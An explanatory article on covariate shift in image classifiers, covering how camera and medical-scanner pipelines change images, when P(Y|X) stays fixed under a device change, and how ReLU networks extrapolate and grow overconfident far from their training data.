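# Covariate shift in deployed image models: camera changes, scanner changes and extrapolation to unseen inputs

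## What covariate shift is

Covariate shift is one way the data a model receives in use can differ from its training data. Some inputs become more common and others less common, but the correct answer for any given input stays the same.

Suppose a firm trains an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, on product photographs that professionals took with studio cameras. Customers then send in pictures from their phones. These show the same kinds of kettles and chairs, and a person would name them in the same way, but the pictures are noisier and the colours differ. The accuracy that the firm measured on studio pictures may not hold for the phone pictures. Amos Storkey opens his chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, with nearly the same case, in which a camera company has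 written recognition software for its own cameras and now wants to sell it for use on others.

An exact statement takes a little notation. X stands for the input, here the grid of pixel values, and Y for the label, the correct category. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of picture and label, and it always splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

P(X) is how often each picture occurs. P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the picture. The probability of "kettle" is close to 1 for a sharp photograph of a kettle, but for a dark blur the probability is divided among several labels. The training distribution is the population of pictures the developers fit the model on, and the deployment distribution is the population people use it on.

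Training means choosing, from a family of candidate functions, the function f with the smallest average error on the training examples. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, a review of these problems in medicine, write that average as

(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

where n is the number of examples and the loss L measures how far the prediction f(xᵢ) lies from the true label yᵢ, for instance by the squared difference. The developers would like to minimise the expected loss on all future inputs, which they cannot compute, so the average over the training examples stands in for it. It is a good stand-in only if the examples and the future inputs come from the same distribution. Developers usually hold back a random part of their data as a test set, and this catches a model that has merely memorised its examples. But a random split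 leaves both parts with the same distribution, so a high test score gives no warning about a change of camera.

Covariate shift is the case in which the second factor changes and the first does not:

P_train(X) ≠ P_deploy(X), while P_train(Y|X) = P_deploy(Y|X)

In statistics, a covariate is an input variable. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). He had in mind sample surveys and designed experiments, where the observed inputs follow a different distribution from those in the whole population. He later recalled that he had coined the term for the paper's title, and that he concluded it had failed to convey this context when a colleague at a workshop asked him to explain the name.

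The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that have a non-zero chance of occurring under it. If the studio would never take a picture by candlelight, candlelit pictures lie outside the support of the training distribution. The definition of covariate shift allows all, some or none of the deployment pictures to lie inside the training support.

### Label shift and concept shift

The joint distribution can also be written as P(X|Y) P(Y). In label shift, P(Y), the frequency of the labels, changes while P(X|Y), the distribution of images within each label, stays the same. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) gives the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays, trained on data from the summer, when the disease is rare, and used in winter, when it is common. Pneumonia looks the same in both seasons, but an ambiguous X-ray is more likely to show it in winter.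 In a hypothetical case, a faint shadow appears in 50% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of those without. If 2% of patients have the disease in summer and 20% in winter, Bayes' rule gives a patient with the shadow a 17% chance of having it in summer and a 71% chance in winter. Dockès and colleagues note that someone who knows the new frequency can use the same rule to correct the model's probabilities without retraining.

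In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses a strict definition that also requires P(X) to stay the same, and it counts changes in contrast and brightness as covariate shift. For example, a hospital's pathologists might adopt a new grading standard, so that some slides they used to call grade 2 now count as grade 3. This is concept shift because the correct labels change for the same images, and it cannot be detected from unlabelled slides.

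*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the same shift can meet the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift, unless covariate shift also requires P(X|Y) to change. This happens when each image determines its label. For example, if a collection contains only unmistakable cats and dogs and the share of dogs doubles, the mix of images changes, but each image keeps its label and the dogs look the same as before.

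*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) relates the choice between covariate shift and label shift to the direction of causation. Covariate shift suits problems in which the input causes the label. Label shift suits those in which the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms and objects cause what a sensor records. On that view, images naturally fit label shift. But label shift assumes that P(X|Y) stays fixed, and a new camera changes it by changing how objects are turned into images. Whether P(Y|X) stays the same depends on what the device does to the image.

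Whether a shift counts as covariate shift also depends on how the training set was selected. Dockès and colleagues imagine a model that estimates tumour volume from a CT scan made with a contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue stand out. If researchers discard the noisiest scans, they select on the image alone, so P(Y|X) stays the same and the result is covariate shift. If patients who received a low dose of the agent are less likely to enter the dataset, P(Y|X) changes even though no labels do. In the review's toy model, the image value is the tumour volume plus the dose plus noise, so among the remaining, mostly high-dose patients, a given image value goes with a smaller tumour on average than in the full population.

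### Why an unchanged P(Y|X) does not protect a model

*Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) raises the puzzle of why a model should do worse when the right answer for each picture is the same as before. The thesis uses "domain shift" as another name for covariate shift.

Covariate shift is not a problem for an ideal model. Tian (2024) explains why in *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides. Suppose the family of candidate models contains the true P(Y|X), and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. At any input x, a candidate's expected loss exceeds that of the truth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. The truth is therefore at least as good as every other candidate at every x, and so also on average,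 however often each x occurs. Shimodaira likewise showed that when the family contains the truth and data are plentiful, ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting, which minimises this loss on the training examples, is optimal even under covariate shift.

Real models can fall short of this because the family does not contain the truth. Let the true relation be y = x², without noise, and let the model be a straight line. On inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, the line with the smallest average squared error is

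y = x − 1/6

Its slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x, which is 1/12 over 1/12, and it passes through the point of averages, x = 1/2 and y = 1/3. The same calculation on inputs from 1 to 2 gives

y = 3x − 13/6

At x = 2, the first line gives 1.83 and the second gives 3.83, while the true value is 4. Each is the best straight line for its own inputs, with an average squared error of 1/180 on them. On the range from 1 to 2, the first line's average squared error is 241/180, which is 241 times as large. The rule y = x² is the same in both ranges, but the curve is steeper in the upper one. A straight line has only one slope, and the training inputs determined that slope.

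A shift can do harm even when the new inputs stay largely within the old range. In Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' volume, Takafumi Kanamori and Shimodaira fit a line to data from y = x³ − x plus noise. Their training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The inputs of interest have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, a range that the training data mostly cover. Within that range the cubic is close to a falling straight line, but further to the right it turns and climbs, and the training points there tilt the fit upwards. Their set-up implies that the best line has a slope of 0.5 for the training inputs and −0.73 for the inputs of interest, so the model gets the direction wrong in a region from which it had examples. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) states more generally that when a predictor has limited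 complexity, good performance on the training data guarantees nothing about its performance on a different test distribution.

Image classifiers are far more flexible than straight lines, and this helps. If we add an x² term to the line above, the model can represent the true function, and any three different points between 0 and 1 determine the parabola, which gives 4 at x = 2. Dockès and colleagues saw a similar advantage in real records. They trained models on 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study, to predict who smoked, and tested them on 9,000, sometimes with a different mix of ages. Predictions got worse when the ages differed, but a flexible model beat a linear one with or without the shift, so the simpler model would not have been a safer choice there.

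However, a flexible model can be unreliable when data are finite. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, accept that a sufficiently complex model removes the problem in principle, but respond that an overly complex one has a huge variance, so its predictions depend heavily on the particular sample. The parabola shows how this happens. If we fit it through measurements at x = 0, 0.5 and 1, and the middle measurement is 0.1 too high, the prediction at x = 2 drops from 4 to 3.2. An error that would hardly matter between 0 and 1 has grown eightfold, even though the model family is exactly right.

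### Rare inputs and absent inputs

Developers can do more with the training data when the new inputs were rare in it than when they were missing altogether. Suppose phone pictures make up 2% of the firm's training set. Errors on phone pictures then count for little in the average, and a limited model will fit the studio pictures at their expense. The developers can counter this, for instance by giving phone pictures a larger weight in the average, but only if the set contains some. Dockès and colleagues make the same contrast with sex in a dataset on heart failure. When women are few, researchers can count each woman more heavily until the proportions match the population, but weighting cannot correct a dataset that includes only men.

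The definition of covariate shift is hard to apply to inputs that cannot occur in the training distribution. That distribution assigns them no labels, so there is no training conditional for P_deploy(Y|X) to equal. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) formally states that comparing the two conditional distributions input by input assumes that their supports coincide, which may not be true when P(X) shifts. The paper instead compares pairs of different inputs, one from each distribution, matched by optimal transport, a method for finding how to move one distribution onto another with the least total movement.

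The argument in Tian's slides leaves the same gap. It shows that the true function minimises the training loss, but so does any function that matches it on the training support, whatever values that function takes elsewhere. For example, a function that equals x² up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that fits every training point between 0 and 1 perfectly, but at x = 2 it gives 1 instead of 4. No amount of data between 0 and 1 can distinguish it from the parabola. Prediction outside the training support, or where there are almost no training data, is extrapolation, and its results depend largely on the form of the model.

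In Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' volume, Shai Ben-David constructs an extreme case. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 if the hundredth decimal digit is a 1, and 0 otherwise. The training inputs are spread evenly over the numbers with label 1, and the test inputs over the numbers with label 0. The same rule labels both sets, so he counts this as covariate shift. A model that always answers 1 makes no errors in training but gets every test input wrong. Comparing the share of each set that lies above 0.3, or above any other threshold, would not reveal the shift, because the difference is too small to measure.

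Ben-David concludes that the covariate shift assumption is "practically vacuous" unless one also limits the possible labelling rules, for example to those that a linear function approximates well. He reasons that in a large input space, the same point will hardly ever appear in both the training and the test sample. This is especially relevant to photographs, since two pictures of the same kettle on the same table will differ in thousands of pixels, and nearly every deployment picture is literally new. Whether the model's rule carries over to new pictures depends on whether the training set held pictures similar enough in the respects that matter for the label, which cannot be determined by comparing pixel values alone.

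## How a camera or scanner changes the image, and whether P(Y|X) still holds

Two phones at the same spot will produce different pictures of the same kettle, because manufacturers differ in how they build and tune the steps that turn light into an image file. X-ray machines and other medical scanners use a similar series of steps. Researchers use the term "acquisition shift" for a change in how the same scene or patient is turned into an image. Whether such a shift is also a covariate shift depends on what the steps do to the image and where the labels come from.

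### From the scene to the file

The lens and its opening, the aperture, limit how much light reaches the sensor. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), a survey of how phone cameras work, gives the size of a modern phone sensor as roughly 5 by 4 mm. Many DSLRs, the larger cameras with interchangeable lenses, have 36 by 24 mm sensors, with 43 times the area. The phone's small aperture collects around a hundredth of the light that a DSLR's does. The number of photons reaching the sensor varies at random, so a weaker signal is noisier relative to its strength, and the phone must amplify the noise along with the signal. The lens also darkens the corners of the picture and blurs fine detail by spreading each point of the scene over a small spot on the sensor.

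The sensor is a grid of light detectors, each behind a red, green or blue filter, so each pixel records only one colour. The filters differ between makes and models, so the same red kettle gives different raw values on each. A detector can hold only a limited charge, so every part of the scene bright enough to fill it gets the same maximum value, an effect photographers call clipping.

The image signal processor (ISP), a dedicated chip, then turns the raw readings into a viewable picture. The order of its steps varies somewhat between designs, but it usually begins by subtracting the small positive value that the sensor outputs in complete darkness, filling in defective pixels from their neighbours and brightening the corners. Demosaicing then estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from the surrounding pixels, so two thirds of the colour values in the picture are estimates. This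 can blur fine edges, and it mixes the noise of neighbouring pixels. Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022), in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, treat the errors in raw data as independent from pixel to pixel, and point out that noise that has passed through the processing differs from noise added to a finished picture.

Denoising replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

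ŷⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the noisy value at pixel i, and the weights for each j add up to 1. In the bilateral filter, pixel i gets less weight the further it is from pixel j and the more their values differ, so the filter smooths small differences and keeps large ones. The manufacturer sets how large a difference must be for the filter to keep it. If that threshold is high, the filter removes the weave of a chair's fabric along with the noise.

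White balance corrects for the colour of the light by dividing each colour channel by an estimate of the light's strength in that channel. Cameras commonly make this estimate from the picture itself, so two algorithms can give the same white kettle different tints. A 3×3 matrix then converts the sensor's colours into a standard set, as *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes, and a lookup table adjusts them to produce the look the manufacturer prefers. According to *Mobile Computational Photography*, cameras sold in Asia and South America often have slightly more vivid colours than those sold in Europe and North America, even within the same camera model.

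The tone curve maps each input brightness r to an output brightness s = T(r), both on a scale from 0 to 1. It adjusts the contrast and reduces the sensor's 1,024 to 16,384 levels to the 256 or 1,024 levels of the output. A global curve applies the same mapping to every pixel and never reverses the order of two brightness levels. However, *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) reports that most modern ISPs use local tone mapping, which also depends on the surrounding pixels. A point in a shadow can then come out brighter than a point that was lighter in the scene. Finally, JPEG compression splits the image into coarse and fine patterns and rounds the strength of each, which mostly removes the finest detail.

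Many phones also merge several frames into each picture. If nothing moves, averaging n frames of equal exposure divides the noise by √n, so four frames halve it. Moving objects can leave ghosts along their edges if the frames do not line up.

Even two cameras with the same ISP chip can produce different pictures, because each manufacturer sets its own parameters and can modify the algorithms.

### X-rays, CT, MRI and pathology slides

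An X-ray detector records how much of the beam passes through the body. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (Goldring, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) describes how a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, is produced. The tube's voltage and filter determine the beam's energy and therefore the contrast between tissues. The detector affects sharpness and noise. A higher dose generally gives a better image but exposes the woman to more radiation, and countries set up their machines differently. Software then corrects for detector faults to produce the "for processing" image, whose brightness range is too wide for the human eye. The manufacturer's proprietary software compresses that range, optimises the contrast and may sharpen or denoise the image to produce the "for presentation" image that radiologists read.

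This processing can change while the machine stays the same. Suppliers update their software, and some adjust it to local preferences. *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality* describes two X-ray machines of the same model at Cambridge University Hospitals that ran with different processing settings chosen by the radiologists. Developers cannot always reprocess old images uniformly. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* notes that the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service does not routinely store unprocessed images because of the cost.

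A CT scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles, and a computer reconstructs cross-sections of the body from them using a filter called a kernel. A smooth kernel suppresses both noise and fine detail, and a sharp kernel keeps more of both. In *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques*, Yadav, Welland and colleagues (2025) isolated the effects of dose and kernel by starting from the raw measurements of 100 chest scans. They added noise to imitate 25% and 10% of the original dose, then reconstructed the scans at all three doses with a smooth, a medium and a sharp kernel. This gave nine versions of each scan, all from the same patient and scanner. They computed numerical features of the lungs and measured how well these agreed across versions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Intensity features, such as average brightness, agreed at 0.97, but texture features agreed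 at only 0.50.

The review *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* likewise reports that the kernel is often the largest source of variation in such features. Newer scanners reconstruct images with neural networks, which can change the texture substantially even when averages stay fairly stable. Hospitals can reduce some of these differences in advance. In *Quantitative CT reconstruction kernel harmonization for multi‐site lung cancer screening*, Jordan and Misseldine (2025) scanned a standard test object on six scanner models from three manufacturers and measured the kernels' sharpness and noise texture to match them.

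CT pixel values have a calibrated scale, on which water is 0. MRI, which images soft tissue with magnetic fields and radio signals, has no standard scale that different scanners can reproduce. *Image harmonization improves consistency of intra-rater delineations of MS lesions* adds that simple rescaling generally does not remove the differences. Operators choose the sequence of radio pulses to make particular tissues stand out, and *Acquisition-invariant brain MRI segmentation with informative uncertainties* explains that the information lies in the contrast between tissues rather than in the values. Even scanners of the same model can differ because of hardware, software and maintenance, according to *Scanner-agnostic MRI harmonization via SSIM-guided disentanglement*.

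Pathology laboratories cut a thin slice of tissue and stain it, usually with one dye that turns cell nuclei blue-purple and another that turns most of the rest pink. The depth of each colour depends on the laboratory's dyes and timings, so slides can differ before anyone scans them. A slide scanner is a microscope with a camera, so much of the camera pipeline applies to it. Oala and colleagues write that colour filters, optical blur and mechanical drift also affect microscope images.

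### Anatomy, image and label

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) add a third variable, Z, to X and Y. Z is the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and the image X is an imperfect measurement of it. A new scanner, resolution or protocol changes P(X|Z), the probability of each image given the anatomy, even if the patients are the same as before. Castro et al. call this change acquisition shift.

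They distinguish acquisition shift from four other shifts, and give a rough equivalent for each in the vocabulary of general machine learning:

| Shift | What changes | Example | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shift | The mix of anatomies, P(Z) | Older patients | Covariate shift |
| Annotation shift | The label for a given image | A different grading scale | Concept shift |
| Prevalence shift | The frequency of each label, P(Y) | A disease becomes more common | Target shift, or label shift |
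| Manifestation shift | The anatomy that goes with a given label | A disease affects the body differently | Conditional shift |
| Acquisition shift | The image of a given anatomy | A different scanner | Domain shift |

Several kinds of shift can occur at once. In one example, researchers train a model on brain scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner, mostly of older patients. Hospitals then use the model with conventional 1.5-tesla scanners on patients with a different spread of ages. The change in scanner causes acquisition shift, and the change in ages causes population shift.

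### Causal and anticausal prediction

Whether acquisition shift leaves P(Y|X) unchanged depends on whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. To tell which, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label could have been different if someone had digitally edited the image before it was labelled.

When radiologists outline a tumour on an MRI scan, the image causes the label, because editing the scan could change the outline. Predicting the outline from the scan is causal prediction, from cause to effect. When a laboratory diagnoses a skin lesion from a biopsy, editing a photograph of the lesion would not affect the diagnosis. The disease causes the lesion's appearance, so predicting the disease from the photograph is anticausal prediction, from effect to cause. Prediction from the same photograph would be causal if the label came from a dermatologist who looked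 at the photograph and called the lesion "suspicious".

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, explain why the direction matters. They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs. Their example is the way cells splice genetic sequences, where the sequences differ between species but the basic splicing mechanism can be the same. In causal prediction the mechanism is P(Y|X), so a change in P(X) gives no reason to expect a change in P(Y|X). In anticausal prediction the mechanism is P(X|Y). For instance, a person intends to write a 7, and the intention causes the image of the digit. P(Y|X) then follows from the mechanism by Bayes' rule:

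P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X)

It changes, in general, if either the mechanism or the frequency of the labels changes.

A new scanner can be put into the same terms. With tumour outlines, the anatomy causes the image and the image causes the label:

P(Z,X,Y) = P(Z) P(X|Z) P(Y|X)

The scanner changes only P(X|Z). P(Y|X), which describes how the radiologists outline a given image, stays the same, so this acquisition shift is a covariate shift. But the correct label is whatever the radiologists would draw on the new image, which may differ from the true extent of the tumour. Castro and colleagues note that a model trained on such outlines learns to replicate the annotation process. If the new scanner blurs the tumour's edge and the radiologists would draw it too large, the model should do the same. The argument also assumes that the radiologists work from the image alone. If they also use a known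 diagnosis, P(Y|X) depends partly on how well the image indicates that diagnosis, which a new scanner can change.

With biopsy results, the disease causes the anatomy and the anatomy causes the image:

P(Y,Z,X) = P(Y) P(Z|Y) P(X|Z)

We have to derive P(Y|X) from the factors. We sum P(X|Z) P(Z|Y) over all possible anatomies Z to get P(X|Y), then apply Bayes' rule. The new scanner has changed P(X|Z), so P(Y|X) will usually change too. It may stay the same in special cases, but the way the data arise doesn't guarantee this.

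Goldring and colleagues describe how P(Y|X) could change in mammography. Tumours generally have fuzzy or spiky edges, while benign cysts have sharp ones. Some image processing sharpens or blurs edges, which makes the two look more alike. After an update that sharpens edges more strongly, a sharp edge would be weaker evidence of a cyst, even though the patients' disease had not changed.

### Two scanners and one score

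The effect is easy to calculate if each image yields a single score. Suppose that on scanner A the score follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and that its mean is 100 for healthy patients and 130 for diseased ones. Half of the patients have the disease. Dividing the two densities at a score x and taking the logarithm gives the log-odds of disease:

ln [P(diseased|x) / P(healthy|x)] = 0.3 (x − 115)

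At x = 125 this is 3, which means odds of about 20 to 1, or a 95% chance of disease.

Scanner B adds 20 to every score. The same patients now have means of 120 and 150, and the log-odds are 0.3 (x − 135). At x = 125 this is −3, so the chance of disease is 5%. P(Y|X) has changed, and so has P(X|Y), so this is neither covariate shift nor label shift.

Suppose the developers used scanner A to choose an operating point of 115, the score above which the model reports disease. On A, this gives a sensitivity of 93% (the share of diseased patients it detects) and a specificity of 93% (the share of healthy patients it clears). On B, sensitivity rises to almost 100%, but specificity falls to 31%. Among 500 healthy patients, false alarms rise from 33 to 346.

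The AUC, the probability that a random diseased patient scores higher than a random healthy one, is 98% on both scanners, because adding 20 to every score does not change their order. A validation study that reported only the AUC on scanner B would miss the problem. If a hospital ranked patients from both scanners in one list, with half on each, the AUC would fall to 93%, because more healthy patients from B would score above diseased patients from A. Moving the threshold on B to 135 would restore the original sensitivity and specificity, but someone would first have to find out that the offset was 20.

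### One rule for both scanners

The example reduces an image to one number, but real images contain more information, usually including traces of the device. If the model can use these traces to identify the scanner, a score of 125 with A's traces and a score of 125 with B's traces are different inputs. One rule can then give the right probability for both, using 0.3 (x − 115) for images with A's traces and 0.3 (x − 135) for images with B's. P(Y|X) is then the same function before and after the change of scanner, so the change is a covariate shift.

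Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, consider a variable V, such as age or body mass index, that affects both the disease Y and the measurement X. They show formally that when the distribution of V shifts, P(Y|X) generally changes but P(Y|X,V) does not. The two are equal when X determines V. In one of their simulations, high values of X indicate disease when V = 0 and health when V = 1. A predictor that uses only X, fitted to a population in which 40% have V = 1, does worse than guessing once that share exceeds 80%, while a predictor that uses both X and V stays as good as the best possible one. Their V describes the patient, but the same algebra applies when V identifies the device, provided that each device keeps producing the same kind of image and is used on the same mix of patients.

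Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether images carry such traces. They took 47 visual encoders, networks that turn images into numbers for use in other tasks, and trained simple linear classifiers to predict facts about the camera from those numbers. They masked the central 95% of each image so that the classifiers couldn't guess the camera from the photograph's subject. Using only the remaining border, the classifiers for every encoder trained on images paired with text picked the right manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time, and some passed 30%, against 11% by chance. Processing was easier to recognise, and with whole images, the classifiers for some of these encoders identified with over 80% accuracy which of six JPEG compression levels had been applied.

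These results show that devices leave traces, but not that every image can be traced to its device. Masking 95% of the image makes the camera test harder, so accuracy on whole images could be higher. Where the traces are ambiguous, P(Y|X) depends on the share of images that comes from each device. If the scanners in the example left no traces and each scanned half of the patients, a score of 125 would mean a 50% chance of disease.

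Although one rule is correct for both scanners, developers who have images only from A cannot tell it from a rule that ignores the traces and always uses 0.3 (x − 115), because the two give the same answers on all of those images. Similarly, data between 0 and 1 could not distinguish the parabola from a function that levels off at 1. Schölkopf and colleagues note that learning from finite data may favour simple functions. In the example, the simpler rule ignores the traces and has a specificity of 31% on scanner B.

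Authors differ in how they apply the term "covariate shift" to changes of device. Castro and colleagues link it to a change in the patients, and link a change of scanner to "domain shift". Oala and colleagues prefer "dataset drift" for the effects of a change in processing, but mention that some others call this covariate shift. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, note that the same concept has several names in the literature, and use "covariate shifts" loosely for sudden differences between training and real-world data. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, sort differences between hospitals and scanners into covariate, label, conditional and concept shift.

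Calling a change of scanner a covariate shift, in the strict sense, means claiming that P(Y|X) has stayed the same. That claim needs a reason, for example that annotators made the labels from the images alone, or that the images identify their device. Calling the change an "acquisition shift" doesn't require this claim, since the term only describes how the images came to differ.

### Lost information

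Scanner B shifted the scores but kept healthy and diseased patients equally far apart, so a correction could undo all the harm. But noise and blur remove information. Suppose scanner C has the same means as A, 100 and 130, but extra noise raises the standard deviation from 10 to 20. The AUC falls from 98% to 86%. The best threshold is still 115, but sensitivity and specificity both drop from 93% to 77%. A model trained on scanner A would also be overconfident on C. At a score of 125 it would give a 95% chance of disease, when the true figure is 68%. Retraining on labelled images from C would correct that probability, but no rule based on the score could reduce the overall error rate.

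Someone who knows the camera's settings can reverse some steps in its pipeline. White balance divides each channel by a number, so multiplying by the same number restores the original values, and a tone curve that always rises has an inverse. Clipping and rounding are irreversible. When an ISP maps 16,384 raw levels to 256, each output level stands for 64 raw levels on average, and the file no longer shows which one the sensor recorded. Sharpening can partly reverse blur, but it also amplifies noise, and detail weaker than the noise stays hidden.

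Any correction works from the image file, so its output cannot contain more information about the patient's disease than the file does. It can still help a particular model, for example by removing noise that the model handles badly. Yadav and colleagues trained neural networks to convert their altered CT images to the full dose and medium kernel. On the worst images, which combined a sharp kernel with 10% of the dose, the networks that scored highest on structural similarity to the reference raised it from 0.22 to 0.75, where 1 means identical. But this measure compares how images look, not how well they support a diagnosis. A network can also fill gaps with detail typical of its training scans, which may look right without being true of the patient. If noise has completely hidden a small nodule, the hospital has to scan the patient again at a higher dose to see it.

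## What a network computes on inputs outside its training range

A model's predictions outside the range of its training data depend largely on its mathematical form. Many image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs). Along any straight path away from the training data, the output of such a network eventually becomes linear.

### Straight lines past the last kink

A network passes an image through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. A ReLU keeps this sum if it is positive and otherwise outputs 0:

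σ(t) = max(0, t)

With one layer of such units between input and output, the network computes

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ hold the weights and b₁ and b₂ the biases. For a given input, each unit is either on, with a positive sum, or off. While no unit switches, σ does nothing except delete the units that are off. We can then replace it with a fixed matrix D, which has a 1 on its diagonal for each unit that is on and 0 everywhere else:

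f(x) = (W₂DW₁) x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂)

While no unit switches on or off, D stays fixed and the output is a fixed matrix times x plus a fixed vector, so it changes at a constant rate in any given direction. When a unit switches, D changes and so does the slope. If x is a single number, the graph is a series of straight segments joined at kinks. The same argument applies to each further layer. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) explains that it also covers convolutions, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, and pooling, which replaces neighbouring values with their average or maximum.

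A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ on-off patterns, so it has finitely many pieces. Each piece is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If we move away from the origin in a fixed direction, we therefore can't re-enter a piece after leaving it, and after finitely many crossings we stay in one piece for ever.

Suppose a network fits x² on inputs from −3 to 3. The curve has a slope of 6 at x = 3, so the network's last linear piece will have a slope of about 6. At x = 6 the network gives about 9 + 6 × 3 = 27, but the true value is 36. The error of this line is (x − 3)², so at x = 12 it is 81.

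Narrower pieces hardly improve the prediction outside the training range. If each piece is 1 wide and joins two points on the curve, the error between −3 and 3 is at most 0.25, the last slope is 5, and the prediction at x = 6 is 24. Pieces 0.1 wide cut the largest error inside the range a hundredfold, to 0.0025, but the prediction at x = 6 only rises to 26.7.

More data inside the range has a similarly limited effect. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted x² with networks of twelve units, over a range where the true slope runs from −6 to 6. Raising the number of examples from 5 to 150 cut the error within the range from 0.399 to 0.052. The extra examples mostly moved the kinks to better places, and the number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12.

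A network can output the wrong value and still give the right category. Its last straight piece crosses 10 at x = 3.17 and the true curve crosses at x = 3.16, so if the task is only to decide whether x² exceeds 10, nearly every answer beyond x = 3 is correct. Straight-line continuation is therefore a bigger problem for a model that estimates a quantity, such as a tumour's volume, than for a classifier. It can still make a classifier badly wrong if the true boundary between categories bends outside the training range.

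The output of a tanh or sigmoid unit levels off at both ends. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove that a network of such units with one input approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training range. Such a network would eventually flatten out even if it were fitted to x². Many vision transformers use the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Rocha and colleagues found that their GELU network diverged on both sides, although the shape of a single GELU, which grows linearly on one side and goes to 0 on the other, suggests that the network would flatten on one side.

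### When a straight line is the right continuation

The argument from finitely many pieces does not show where the last kink lies, and it could be far outside the training range. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that in practice the predictions of ReLU networks become nearly linear almost immediately outside the training range. Straight lines fitted to the predictions there always explained more than 99% of the variance. They also proved a version of this result for a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer, trained in infinitely small steps. As the distance t from the origin grows, the difference between the network's slope and the slope's limiting value shrinks at least as fast as 1/t.

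Such a network can extrapolate well only if the target is also close to linear along each direction from the origin. Xu and colleagues' networks failed on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. With suitable training settings, they succeeded on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which has a kink at 0 but is linear along each direction from the origin.

Besides a linear target, Xu and colleagues' second condition is that the training support must cover every direction, as a cube around the origin does. Given enough such data, their idealised network converges to the linear target everywhere. When they restricted some input dimensions to positive values, or held one dimension constant, the errors outside the training range became much larger. If a dimension never varies, the data carry no information about the target's slope in that direction.

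Their example is an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Each feature occurs, but some combinations do not, so the condition fails. By the same reasoning, a training set from a single scanner resembles the experiment with one dimension held constant, because whatever distinguishes that scanner from others is the same in every image. The theorem covers linear targets and idealised networks, so it does not predict how badly a real image classifier will perform on a second scanner.

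### Confidence when the input grows without limit

A classifier computes a score for each category and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With two categories, only the gap g between the scores matters, and the higher-scoring category gets the probability

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

Hein and colleagues ask what happens to this probability when we multiply an input x by an ever larger factor α. Once αx has reached the last piece in its direction, the score of each category k is

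fₖ(αx) = α (vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are that piece's weights and constant for the category. The category with the largest vₖ · x pulls ahead of every other one, and its lead grows in proportion to α. Its probability therefore tends to 1. If the gap in a two-category problem were equal to α, the confidence would be 73% at α = 1, 95% at α = 3 and 99.9% at α = 7.

The theorem holds for almost every starting input. It requires that no two categories have identical weights on the relevant linear piece, a condition that normally trained networks almost always meet. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to make a network less confident, only delays the effect, because the gap between the scores still grows without limit. By contrast, Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near stored examples, gives every category nearly the same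 probability far from the data.

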